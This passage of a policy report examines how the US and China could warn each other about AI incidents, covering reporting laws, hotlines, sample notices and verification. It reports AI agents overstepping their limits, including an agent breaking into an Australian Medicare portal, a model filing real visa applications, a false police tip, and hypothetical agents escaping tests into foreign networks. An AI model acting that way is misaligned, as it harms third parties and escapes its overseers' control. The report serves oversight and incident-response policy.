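Advance notice would therefore be especially useful for open weights, and Beijing may be growing more concerned about them. Bessent told Axios that Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their open-source models were, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. That is an American official's account of Chinese thinking, but the CAC and the state planning agency have also sent representatives to AI laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

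Requiring notice of every open-weight release could overwhelm officials with messages about small, harmless models. The two governments could instead require notice only if a model passed an agreed capability threshold or if its developer had not tested it for serious dangers. The second condition would prevent developers from avoiding notice by skipping the tests.

### A secret military training run

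A military project could escape most of the advance triggers because the armed forces may never release the model and would keep its test results secret. A compute or cluster threshold could cover the training run, but both governments would probably demand a national security exemption. The EU AI Act already excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The exemption would cover some of the runs that a rival most wants to know about. It would also create a loophole, since a government could classify a company's large training run as military work. A yearly limit on withheld notices, like the one in the China-Russia missile agreement, would narrow this loophole only if each side could tell when the other had exceeded it.

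The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit concerns human involvement in military decisions. It would not fill this gap, because a government could train a secret model for years without violating the understanding.

An incident rule could still apply to the same project. If a military AI agent escaped during a test and entered a foreign hospital's network, the hospital would need the same technical warning as it would about a civilian agent. Karson and Koh's exclusion of clearly hostile state acts would not cover such an accident. The government responsible for the agent could say the intrusion was accidental and explain how to stop it without describing the project's purpose. But even that message would confirm that the agent belonged to the government, which might stay silent to protect the secret.

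## How a government would learn of the event first

Private companies train and run most frontier models, so the two governments can warn each other only about events that a company has reported or that officials have discovered themselves. In the United States, most of this reporting is voluntary, and individual states set the binding rules. China has binding national rules with short deadlines, but they mainly cover public services and ordinary cyber incidents.

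### What Washington learns before a release

The federal government once came close to receiving regular reports on large training runs. In September 2024, while President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to carry out its reporting requirement. Each quarter, companies would have told the bureau about any run above 10²⁶ operations under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau could then have asked who held the model weights, how the company protected them and what its safety tests had found. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* warned that quarterly reports might miss a sudden breakthrough, and recommended that the bureau request extra reports when it needed them.

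BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal duty to report training runs has replaced it. An official who wanted to tell Beijing about a coming run would have to rely on what the developer volunteered.

CAISI sees some models before release. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after they came out. These agreements are voluntary, and their stated purpose is research and testing, not incident reporting.

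Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added another voluntary route, for models with advanced cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. A leaked draft had proposed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

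With thirty days' lead time, Washington could give Beijing ten days' notice of a release. But the order rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer may offer two days or none. The threshold covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help design a pathogen might never qualify. The order also calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, which would bar officials from passing what they learned to a foreign government unless the terms made an exception. Outsiders could not check for such an exception in early September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging Trump to publish the framework.

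A bill introduced on 10 November would make the review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more. If Congress passed the bill, the US government would reliably know about major American releases in advance, but it would still not get advance notice of the training runs behind them.

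### What Washington learns after an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the first binding American deadlines for reporting AI incidents. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the office, normally every three months.

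GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a Geneva security institute, notes that SB 53 covers theft of weights and loss of control. But the statute counts these only if they cause death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that entered a Chinese hospital's network and injured nobody would probably fall outside the law.

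New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report, less time than California's SB 53, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Both laws direct companies to report to state offices. California may forward a report to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require it to.

Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, but a company could follow it fully without telling any federal office about an escape. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal oversight team, hire an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee. The team and the auditor report to that committee, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the accord creates no government auditor.

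Federal officials began asking for incident reports in October, after Anthropic disclosed a series of accidents. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the government's response. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had announced on 4 October, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a reporting process.

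The next day NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. The practices let companies report a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Companies can also report near misses. This is much closer than California's definition to what an incident channel needs, because officials could hear about an escape before it injured anyone.

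The task force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that no one had specified how officials would monitor compliance or punish a failure to report. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). His deputy, Scott Kupor, wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims independently (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The task force's recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation, by early February 2027.

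| Route | What federal officials learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | What a submitted model can do | Before and after release, by arrangement |
| June 2026 order | That a model with advanced cyber skills is coming | Up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it |
| SB 53 | Incidents that California chooses to forward | After the developer's report, due within 15 days or 24 hours |
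| RAISE Act | Incidents that New York chooses to forward | From 2027, after a report due within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Nothing directly | Reports stop at the company's board |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incidents that companies disclose | "Immediately", with no published penalty for delay |

Congress may replace parts of this patchwork, but the bills have gaps too. The AI Kill Switch Act would require incidents to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it, because it excludes structured testing and models that a company does not offer to others. A draft from Anthropic would have developers report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and outside evaluators report imminent dangers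 within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Lawmakers also have to decide whether a report should protect the company that makes it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that few systems try both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report. Hoefer sees the same problem in AI, since a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The task force has reportedly urged agencies to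 limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, but this is unconfirmed and comes from a software vendor's page, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

Protection under American law would not stop Chinese prosecutors from using a company's report against it if Washington passed the report to Beijing. American developers might therefore tell their own government less once they knew it shared incident reports with China.

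### What Beijing learns

China's main rules for AI models apply when a company offers a service to the public. The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm registration for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice the CAC expects a company to complete both before it launches a chatbot, so officials learn about the product before it reaches users.

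That knowledge is of limited use for warning Washington. The technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, including content that undermines socialist values, discriminates or infringes copyright. An assessor who follows the list learns much more about a chatbot's answers than about whether the model could break into a power grid.

Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The measures would therefore require no report of a training run, a dangerous test or months of internal use. Publishing a model's weights might not require one either, if the developer offered no public service based on the model. Wei and Heim counted China and the European Union as the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. However, the reporting duty in Article 14 covers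 illegal content and does not help officials learn about an escaped agent.

The rules on cyber incidents set shorter deadlines. Under the CAC's Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, in force since 1 November 2025, an operator of critical infrastructure must report a relatively serious incident within one hour. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, which must inform the national CAC within another hour if the incident is major. A company that does not yet know the cause can send the basic facts and add the rest later.

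Suppose a Chinese developer's agent breaks into a power company in Chengdu and causes a serious outage. The power company must report it within an hour, so Beijing could know within hours. If the agent breaks into a power company in Ohio instead, the victim has no duty to report to the CAC. The developer might argue that it has none either, because its own network is undamaged. The measures define an incident by harm to networks, systems and data, and they apply to organisations that run networks in China or provide services over them. It is uncertain whether they cover harm that a Chinese agent does abroad, which is the case an incident channel is meant to handle.

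In early 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, which includes AI security among the risks that officials must prepare for. The plan covers emergencies of every kind, from earthquakes to epidemics, and mainly assigns duties within the government. News of a grave AI accident could reach China's leaders quickly under the plan, but it does not give developers a specific threshold for reporting a failed test or a strange result in training.

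More specific standards may follow. According to GCSP, a framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ FLOP, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. Such frameworks are guidance, so a developer that ignored one would not necessarily break the law.

The Chinese government probably knows more than its written rules require companies to report. Article 19 of the 2023 measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss limits on releases. The US government also has informal power, and has used export controls to hold back American models. But officials in either country can use this informal power only once they know there is something to ask about.

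### What companies disclose in public

American companies publish more about the dangers of their products than Chinese companies do. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks involving their products, services or customers. The review is part of a project that wants the US-led "open world" to win the AI race, so its publisher had an interest in this result. Others can check the finding against the companies' websites, but it covers only public documents, and a Chinese company that publishes nothing may still report to the CAC.

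The contrast had also weakened by September 2026. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, alongside Anthropic and Meta, among companies that had recently reported incidents months after they happened.

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for disclosing cases in which its models act against their instructions or safety constraints. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable. An intrusion into a foreign government's computers would go on this track, so the cases that matter most to another state have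 no deadline. OpenAI said it was also developing ways to report incidents to the US government.

Even a strict reporting deadline has no effect until the developer notices the event. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October.

### The Medicare break-in, stage by stage

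The Australian case has the most detailed public timeline of any AI incident affecting a foreign government, because ministers released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from those messages. An OpenAI agent that staff had asked to research medical spending broke into the Medicare statistics portal at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in California, so many accounts give that date.

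| Stage | Dates in Australia | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not found the break-in | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| OpenAI's email lies unread | 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours |
| The agency checks the claim before alerting Australia's cyber intelligence service | 11 to 15 September | About 4 days |
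| The cyber intelligence service knows, but the prime minister's office does not | 15 to 19 September | About 4 days |

Even if the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and the incident channel had already been open, the channel could not have shortened the first stage. OpenAI found the break-in only through a review of billions of training and evaluation runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack, and the Australian agency seems not to have noticed the intrusion. Only better monitoring by the developer or the victim would have prevented that 54-day delay.

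For the next 29 days, Washington could not have sent a warning unless OpenAI had informed it. OpenAI told Australian officials that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. A domestic duty to report within 15 days of discovery would have required OpenAI to tell officials by 27 August, two weeks before the email. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August. SB 53 would probably not have helped, since nobody was hurt. A company under either deadline might claim that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished checking, so the rule would have to require an early report of a suspected break-in.

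A channel between governments could have saved most of the five and a half days between the email and the alert to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence service. OpenAI had written to a public address for security tips. Staff checked that inbox once a day and often found hoaxes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A message from another government to an office staffed around the clock would have reached specialists sooner and looked more credible. The last four days of delay were within the Australian government. The agency had rated the incident's impact as low, and a government can be just as slow to brief its own leaders after an official warning.

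At best, the channel would have removed about 6% of the 88 days between the break-in and the alert to the intelligence service. The saving would matter much more in an emergency. If a developer noticed an escape within an hour, but its email sat unread for a day and a half and took another four days to check, those five and a half days would be almost the whole delay, and the agent could be moving through the victim's network throughout.

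## What a notice would say and who would receive it

After a government learns of an AI event, its officials have to write a message that someone in the other government can act on. A warning passes through seven steps: drafting, clearance, transmission, receipt, acknowledgement, follow-up questions and closure.

### From the first call to the last message

In a hypothetical case, an American developer phones CAISI at 15:00 on a Friday in January, when it is 04:00 on Saturday in Beijing. The developer reports that one of its agents has left a test and entered the network of a Chinese logistics company.

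Before drafting a warning, officials have to decide whether the event justifies one. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes a test they could apply. They would first rate the harm on a five-level scale. If it fell below the threshold, they would ask whether containing the incident required other countries' help, and whether any irreversible harm had consequences abroad. A near miss would also justify an alert if it revealed a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries share. The invented case would probably meet the test solely because containing it required other countries' help, even before anyone had measured the damage.

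Such tests can miss real incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tried an eight-criterion test on ten cases and found that the criteria depend on groundwork such as clear definitions. An officer on weekend duty cannot supply that groundwork.

Clearing a notice could take longer than drafting it. Lawyers would check whether the government's agreement with the developer allows it to share the information with a foreign state. Intelligence agencies might object if the notice exposed a software flaw they wanted to keep secret, and the White House might insist on approving anything sent to Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know most about testing models often lack authority and those with authority lack the specialised knowledge.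 An analyst at CAISI might write an accurate warning in half an hour, then wait a day while a senior official with the power to send it finds out whether it is right.

The table compares two routes for the same message. All the times are invented except the 48 hours it takes to set up a call on the Defense Telephone Link.

| Step | Improvised route | Prepared route |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 3 hours | 30 minutes, on an agreed form |
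| Clearance | 24 hours | 1 hour, by a duty officer with authority to send |
| Transmission | 48 hours, by the Defense Telephone Link | 5 minutes, by a permanent text link |
| Translation and finding an expert reader | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 84 hours | 2 hours 35 minutes |

A Chinese specialist would understand the warning at 06:35 on Saturday, Beijing time, by the prepared route and at 16:00 on Tuesday by the improvised one. A faster line alone would still leave 36 hours of delay, all of it inside the two governments. After the line itself, the biggest time saving would come from agreeing in advance which facts a duty officer may send without asking anyone. Senior officials could then clear the more sensitive details for a second message.

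The receiving office needs people who understand AI agents and know whom to call. Triolo told VOA that the job would probably require dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

An acknowledgement should confirm that a person has read the message and passed it to the network's defenders, because an automatic receipt would show only that the message had arrived. The form should state that acknowledging a notice does not mean accepting the sender's account of the cause, because officials who worried that it did might not reply.

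The Chinese side would then ask how to recognise the agent, and the American side would ask whether it was still active in the company's network. Neither side could close the case alone, because the developer can shut down the copies on its own machines, but only the victim can check for copies the agent left behind. The last message should therefore come after both sides have reported what they found.

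### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have emergency telephone lines, but these have failed more than once for political reasons. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. Both times, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered.

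The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries has done little better. Karson and Koh report that China left it dormant during US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again during the balloon incident of 2023. China never formally suspended the line during these incidents, but after Pelosi's visit it cancelled several related military dialogues, which Karson and Koh say made the line effectively unusable.

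Fear of blame is one explanation for the refused call in 2023. It may also explain the earlier silences, since anyone who answers a hotline has to say something. A written notice would avoid part of this problem because it arrives even if nobody wants to talk. Chinese engineers could then block an escaped agent while Chinese diplomats were still deciding how to reply.

### The maritime talks

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in 1998, has a better record. Officers from the two countries meet under it for working-group talks twice a year and a plenary session once a year. The talks cover a narrow subject. DVIDS's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025), a US military release, describes them as discussions between operators about reducing unsafe encounters.

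Godek and Elmgren conclude from precedents like this one that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in it. The Chinese navy's account of the May 2026 session gives an idea of what Beijing gains. According to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*, the officers reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed that good communication helps front-line troops act professionally and avoid miscalculation.

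China nevertheless cancelled the talks in August 2022, days after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed only in April 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to restore military contacts. The balloon crisis happened during those 20 months. The three conditions therefore seem to better explain why the talks were easy to restart than how talks could survive a crisis.

The two sides have met regularly since then. They met in Qingdao in November 2024, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). Reuters reports that they met again in April 2025, in the first working-level military talks of Trump's second term, and in Hawaii that November after several months of trade tensions. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command hosted a session in Honolulu on 28–29 May 2026 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2026), which was the first military contact after the Beijing summit, according to Dang (2026) in the South China Morning Post.

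The maritime talks continued despite a trade dispute but stopped over Taiwan. An AI channel that followed the same pattern could fail when the two countries needed it most, because an unexplained intrusion into military or power networks would be especially alarming during a confrontation over Taiwan.

### A voluntary channel run by civilians

Two proposals from IAPS in 2026 try to learn from this record. Karson and Koh's is for a channel to carry urgent notices. They think the existing lines fall short in speed, expertise, agreed procedures and resilience to political shocks, and they offer seven principles for a new one:

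- Only the United States and China take part, because they lead in frontier AI and more members would bring competing agendas.
- Officials exchange technical facts about incidents and use the channel routinely, so that it is ready in an emergency.
- Participation is voluntary, creates no enforceable commitments and gives neither side an advantage.
- The channel covers shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state actors and unintended effects across borders.
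- Both governments recognise it formally, provide for its renewal and keep funding it.
- Civilian agencies run it.
- The two sides can later widen its scope or admit other countries.

Three tiers would determine when officials use the channel and how it operates. Karson and Koh's preview does not define the tiers, but it draws on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The lowest tier could involve monthly technical exchanges, the middle tier a written notice when an incident occurs, and the highest tier continuous contact during an emergency.

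Under these rules, officials would not use the channel to trade intelligence, argue about AI policy or establish who was responsible for an attack. This should help technical staff speak freely. It would also leave the victim's most urgent question, whether somebody ordered the intrusion, to diplomats using slower channels.

Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that China would demand concessions in exchange for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They reply that neither government has a reason to bargain over a channel if both feel roughly the same danger. They see signs of shared concern in Washington's response to Mythos and in Xi's repeated calls for systems to warn of technological risks.

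However, Beijing might abandon the channel to show anger, just as in 2022 it cancelled talks that it considered useful. Equal fear of AI accidents would protect the channel only if Chinese leaders valued keeping it more than sending that signal again. Voluntary use makes the channel easier to agree on, but it also lets either government abandon it more easily.

### A standing dialogue

Godek and Elmgren propose a series of meetings, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. It would have four functions:

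- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- establishing procedures for incident notices;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing how both sides handled it.

Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for particular subjects. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and would cover both civilian and military matters. The two governments would introduce the structure in phases. For military AI that acts in the physical world, such as armed drones, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the maritime talks, the Defense Telephone Link and the Defense Policy Coordination Talks.

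The two IAPS proposals, both of which Karson Elmgren worked on, fit together fairly well. Participants in the dialogue could write the forms and definitions that the channel needs, then use each real notice to improve them. They could also keep the channel in use by building the habit of talking that Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology recommend.

The proposals differ most over the armed forces. Karson and Koh want to keep the channel out of military institutions, whereas Godek and Elmgren give the military its own part in the dialogue. Both positions make sense if the civilian and military tracks are separate enough that one can continue if the other stops. A civilian office could keep sending notices about commercial agents even if Beijing cancelled the military meetings. But if one coordinating group supervised both tracks, a dispute over drones might also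 stop talks about hospital networks.

### Which agencies should run the channel

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead the American side, with support from CAISI. The department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and its new Bureau of Emerging Threats is expected to deal with AI models that have advanced cyber skills. CAISI has testing agreements with the main developers. The two could share an AI Risk Reduction Center, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. The nuclear centre similarly has a military officer as deputy director.

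CAISI would bring the best technical knowledge but little political protection. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Asia Society also notes that CAISI's sometimes politicised assessments of Chinese models would make it an awkward diplomatic partner.

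The State Department also has a weakness. Neither the 2024 Geneva talks nor the department's post of special envoy for technology survived the change of administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the talks' reliance on generalists, who lacked both technical capacity and authority over frontier models. The new president's lack of support may have mattered just as much.

The case for the Treasury is that Bessent already leads the AI dialogue and could get a quick decision from Trump. But the Treasury has traditionally had a minor role in AI policy, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part. A channel that depends on one minister could also lose its influence when he leaves office.

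Putting the military in charge has some advantages. The armed forces have officers on duty day and night, and they would help decide how to respond to a suspected attack. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, also has strong AI expertise and more influence than the other technical agencies. But it is an intelligence agency, so Chinese officials would probably treat its questions as spying. Military channels have also been among the first that Beijing has closed in disputes.

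The Office of the National Cyber Director is another candidate. It sought the lead on frontier models earlier in the year, but its main work is network defence. KJZZ reports that Trump replaced its director in November after a series of technology outages. The Energy Department has a stronger claim to an advisory role. It has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so it could help with a notice about those risks.

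It would probably be best for Bessent to use his influence to open the channel and for the State Department and CAISI to run it day to day. Military officers could receive copies of urgent notices, but others would send them.

For China, Karson and Koh suggest pairing the Foreign Ministry with the CAC. The ministry would be the State Department's natural partner but lacks technical knowledge. The CAC has that knowledge and access to senior leaders, and it could pass a notice to technical staff without first sending it up the political hierarchy. The CAC could also lead, but because it is both a state body and an organ of the Communist Party, Karson and Koh would have it do so in its state capacity.

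It also matters which Foreign Ministry department receives a notice. The North American department led the Chinese side in Geneva. Sun Xiaobo, who heads the arms control department and coordinates the ministry's AI work, co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. A diplomat from the North American department would be more likely to treat a notice as part of the overall relationship with Washington, while one from the arms control department would have more experience of technical warnings.

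Neither choice would fully solve the problem of expertise. Asia Society finds that Beijing has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. CAISI could send an excellent description of a model's cyber capabilities and have no Chinese counterpart to assess it.

### Two invented notices

Karson and Koh suggest the two governments build a standard form from existing work, such as the OECD's Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents and the AI Incident Database. These are mainly for recording and comparing incidents afterwards, so an emergency form would have to be shorter. The two sample notices below are invented, including the developers, dates and danger scale.

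The first is an advance notice from Beijing to Washington, dated 2 March 2027.

| Field | Invented text | How it helps the recipient | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Developer A will publish the weights of Model 4 | Shows that nobody will be able to recall the model | The developer's launch plans |
| Date | 12 March 2027; this notice remains valid until 15 March | Sets a deadline for preparations | A launch date that competitors could exploit |
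| Danger | Cyber, level 3 of 5 on the agreed scale | Shows which agencies should prepare, and how urgently | A rough measure of the model's ability |
| Systems most at risk | Older remote-access software in factories and hospitals | Tells defenders where to start | A hint about the flaws the model can find |
| Safeguards | The model refuses most requests for attack code, but users can remove this protection | Prevents false confidence | A weakness, though one that users would soon discover |
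| Training compute | Between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP | Adds little to the danger rating | The developer's costs and progress |
| Contact | Duty officer, CAC | Allows questions before the release | Nothing important |

The most useful fields are the date, the danger and the systems at risk. Negotiators could drop training compute without much loss, because a hospital does not need to know how much compute was used to train a model that threatens it. The specimen leaves out the test tasks, the training methods and any unrepaired software flaws the model has found. The developer should report those flaws privately to the software's makers, early enough for them to issue repairs before 12 March.

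The second specimen is Washington's first warning about the escaped agent, which the duty officer sends 90 minutes after the developer's call.

| Field | Invented text | How it helps the recipient | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and time | Incident 1, 15 January 2027, 21:30 UTC | Lets both sides refer to the same event | Nothing important |
| Status | An AI agent left a test at about 18:00 UTC and may still be running | Shows that the danger continues | How long the developer took to notice |
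| Place | A named logistics company in Ningbo, possibly others | Directs defenders to the right network | What the developer can see inside that network |
| Origin | No US government body ordered this activity | Makes a mistaken retaliation less likely | Little, if the agent is commercial |
| Signs to look for | Four internet addresses and two account names | Lets defenders find and block the agent | How the developer tracks its agents |
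| Way in | The remote-login feature of a named product; switch it off | Closes the route | The location of a flaw that others could exploit |
| Request | Block the addresses and preserve all logs | Stops the agent without destroying evidence | Nothing important |
| Still unknown | The number of copies, and whether the agent took data | Warns defenders to keep searching | The limits of the developer's monitoring |
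| Next message | By 00:30 UTC | Tells officials when to expect more | Nothing important |

Officials would argue most over whether to disclose how the agent got in. Chinese defenders need this information at once, but an intelligence agency could use it to break into other networks that run the same product. As a compromise, the specimen names the feature defenders should switch off but doesn't explain how the attack works. A skilled attacker might work out the attack from that, so Washington should alert the software's maker at the same time. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, and an attack that exploited a flaw from a notice could end it quickly.

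The line about origin poses a different problem because Karson and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel. They could reasonably make an exception for a government's statement about its own conduct. Without that statement, the Chinese officers who read the warning would know how to stop the agent but not whether to prepare for another attack.

Some later questions would be too sensitive for a duty officer to answer. Beijing would want to know which files the agent had copied and whether the developer still held them. Washington might want the logistics company's logs, which could contain information about Chinese customers. The form should let either side decline a question and say when it expects to answer, so that a refusal to discuss the files does not delay the next list of addresses to block.

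## How a notice could be checked

In the invented case of the escaped agent, Washington's warning lists four internet addresses. The logistics company in Ningbo can check the warning within minutes by searching its logs for them. Beijing's invented release notice gives a model's training compute as between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and Washington has no similarly easy way to check that range.

The International Atomic Energy Agency asks whether a country's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from the same distinction. Their working paper for the research institute RAND divides the job into four checks:

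- The developer really did what it declared, such as training a particular model on particular data.
- The declared model has the properties it should have, such as a low enough score on a test of dangerous skills.
- No undeclared work is running in the data centres that the recipient knows about.
- No hidden data centres exist that are large enough to matter.

Checking that a notice is complete requires searching for both undeclared work and hidden sites. A government with something to hide would choose the check it was most likely to pass, so the system is only about as strong as the weakest of the four checks.

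Correctness is easier to check because the recipient can take samples. Suppose a developer has recorded a training run in 1,000 segments and falsified 100 of them. An inspector who picks 30 segments at random and repeats the computation has about a 96% chance of catching at least one false segment, since the chance of missing them all is roughly 0.9³⁰, or 4%. The inspector needs to repeat only 3% of the work because the developer has supplied the whole list of segments.

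To look for an undeclared run, the recipient has to consider every place that could hold enough chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Many of them have nothing to do with AI, but an inspector can't know which ones in advance.

### The available methods

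Yonadav Shavit set out an early version of these checks in 2023. He proposed tracking chips from the factory onwards and repeating parts of a declared training run to see whether the results matched. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, a 2024 survey by Akash Wasil and colleagues covered satellites, power monitoring, inspections, chip registers and whistleblowers, but not devices on or beside chips. Scher and Thiergart included such devices in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025, first published in 2024), as did Ben Harack and colleagues in 2025.

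Baker and colleagues set a higher standard, looking for methods that could individually catch a state determined to cheat. They found six candidates: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and inspections for hidden sites as supplements because a determined state could get around them.

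| Method | What it observes | How intrusive it is | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment | Hardly at all, since it needs no permission | In use |
| Power data | How much electricity a site draws, and in what pattern | Moderately, since a utility or site owner must cooperate | Utility records exist, but researchers have tested facility meters that recognise training only in simulation |
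| Chip sales and inventories | Who owns how many chips | Moderately | Researchers already trace owners, but no shared US-China register exists |
| Data-centre inspection | The number and type of chips in a building | Very | Long practice in nuclear arms control, none for AI between rivals |
| Records of computation | Which code and data produced a model | Extremely, unless special hardware protects the contents | Limited prototypes |
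| Devices on or beside chips | What the chips compute, or how hard they work | Very | Some exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | Moderately to very | Could start with little preparation |
| Independent testing of a model | What the model can do | Little after release, very before it | In use between governments and companies |

### What satellites can and cannot find

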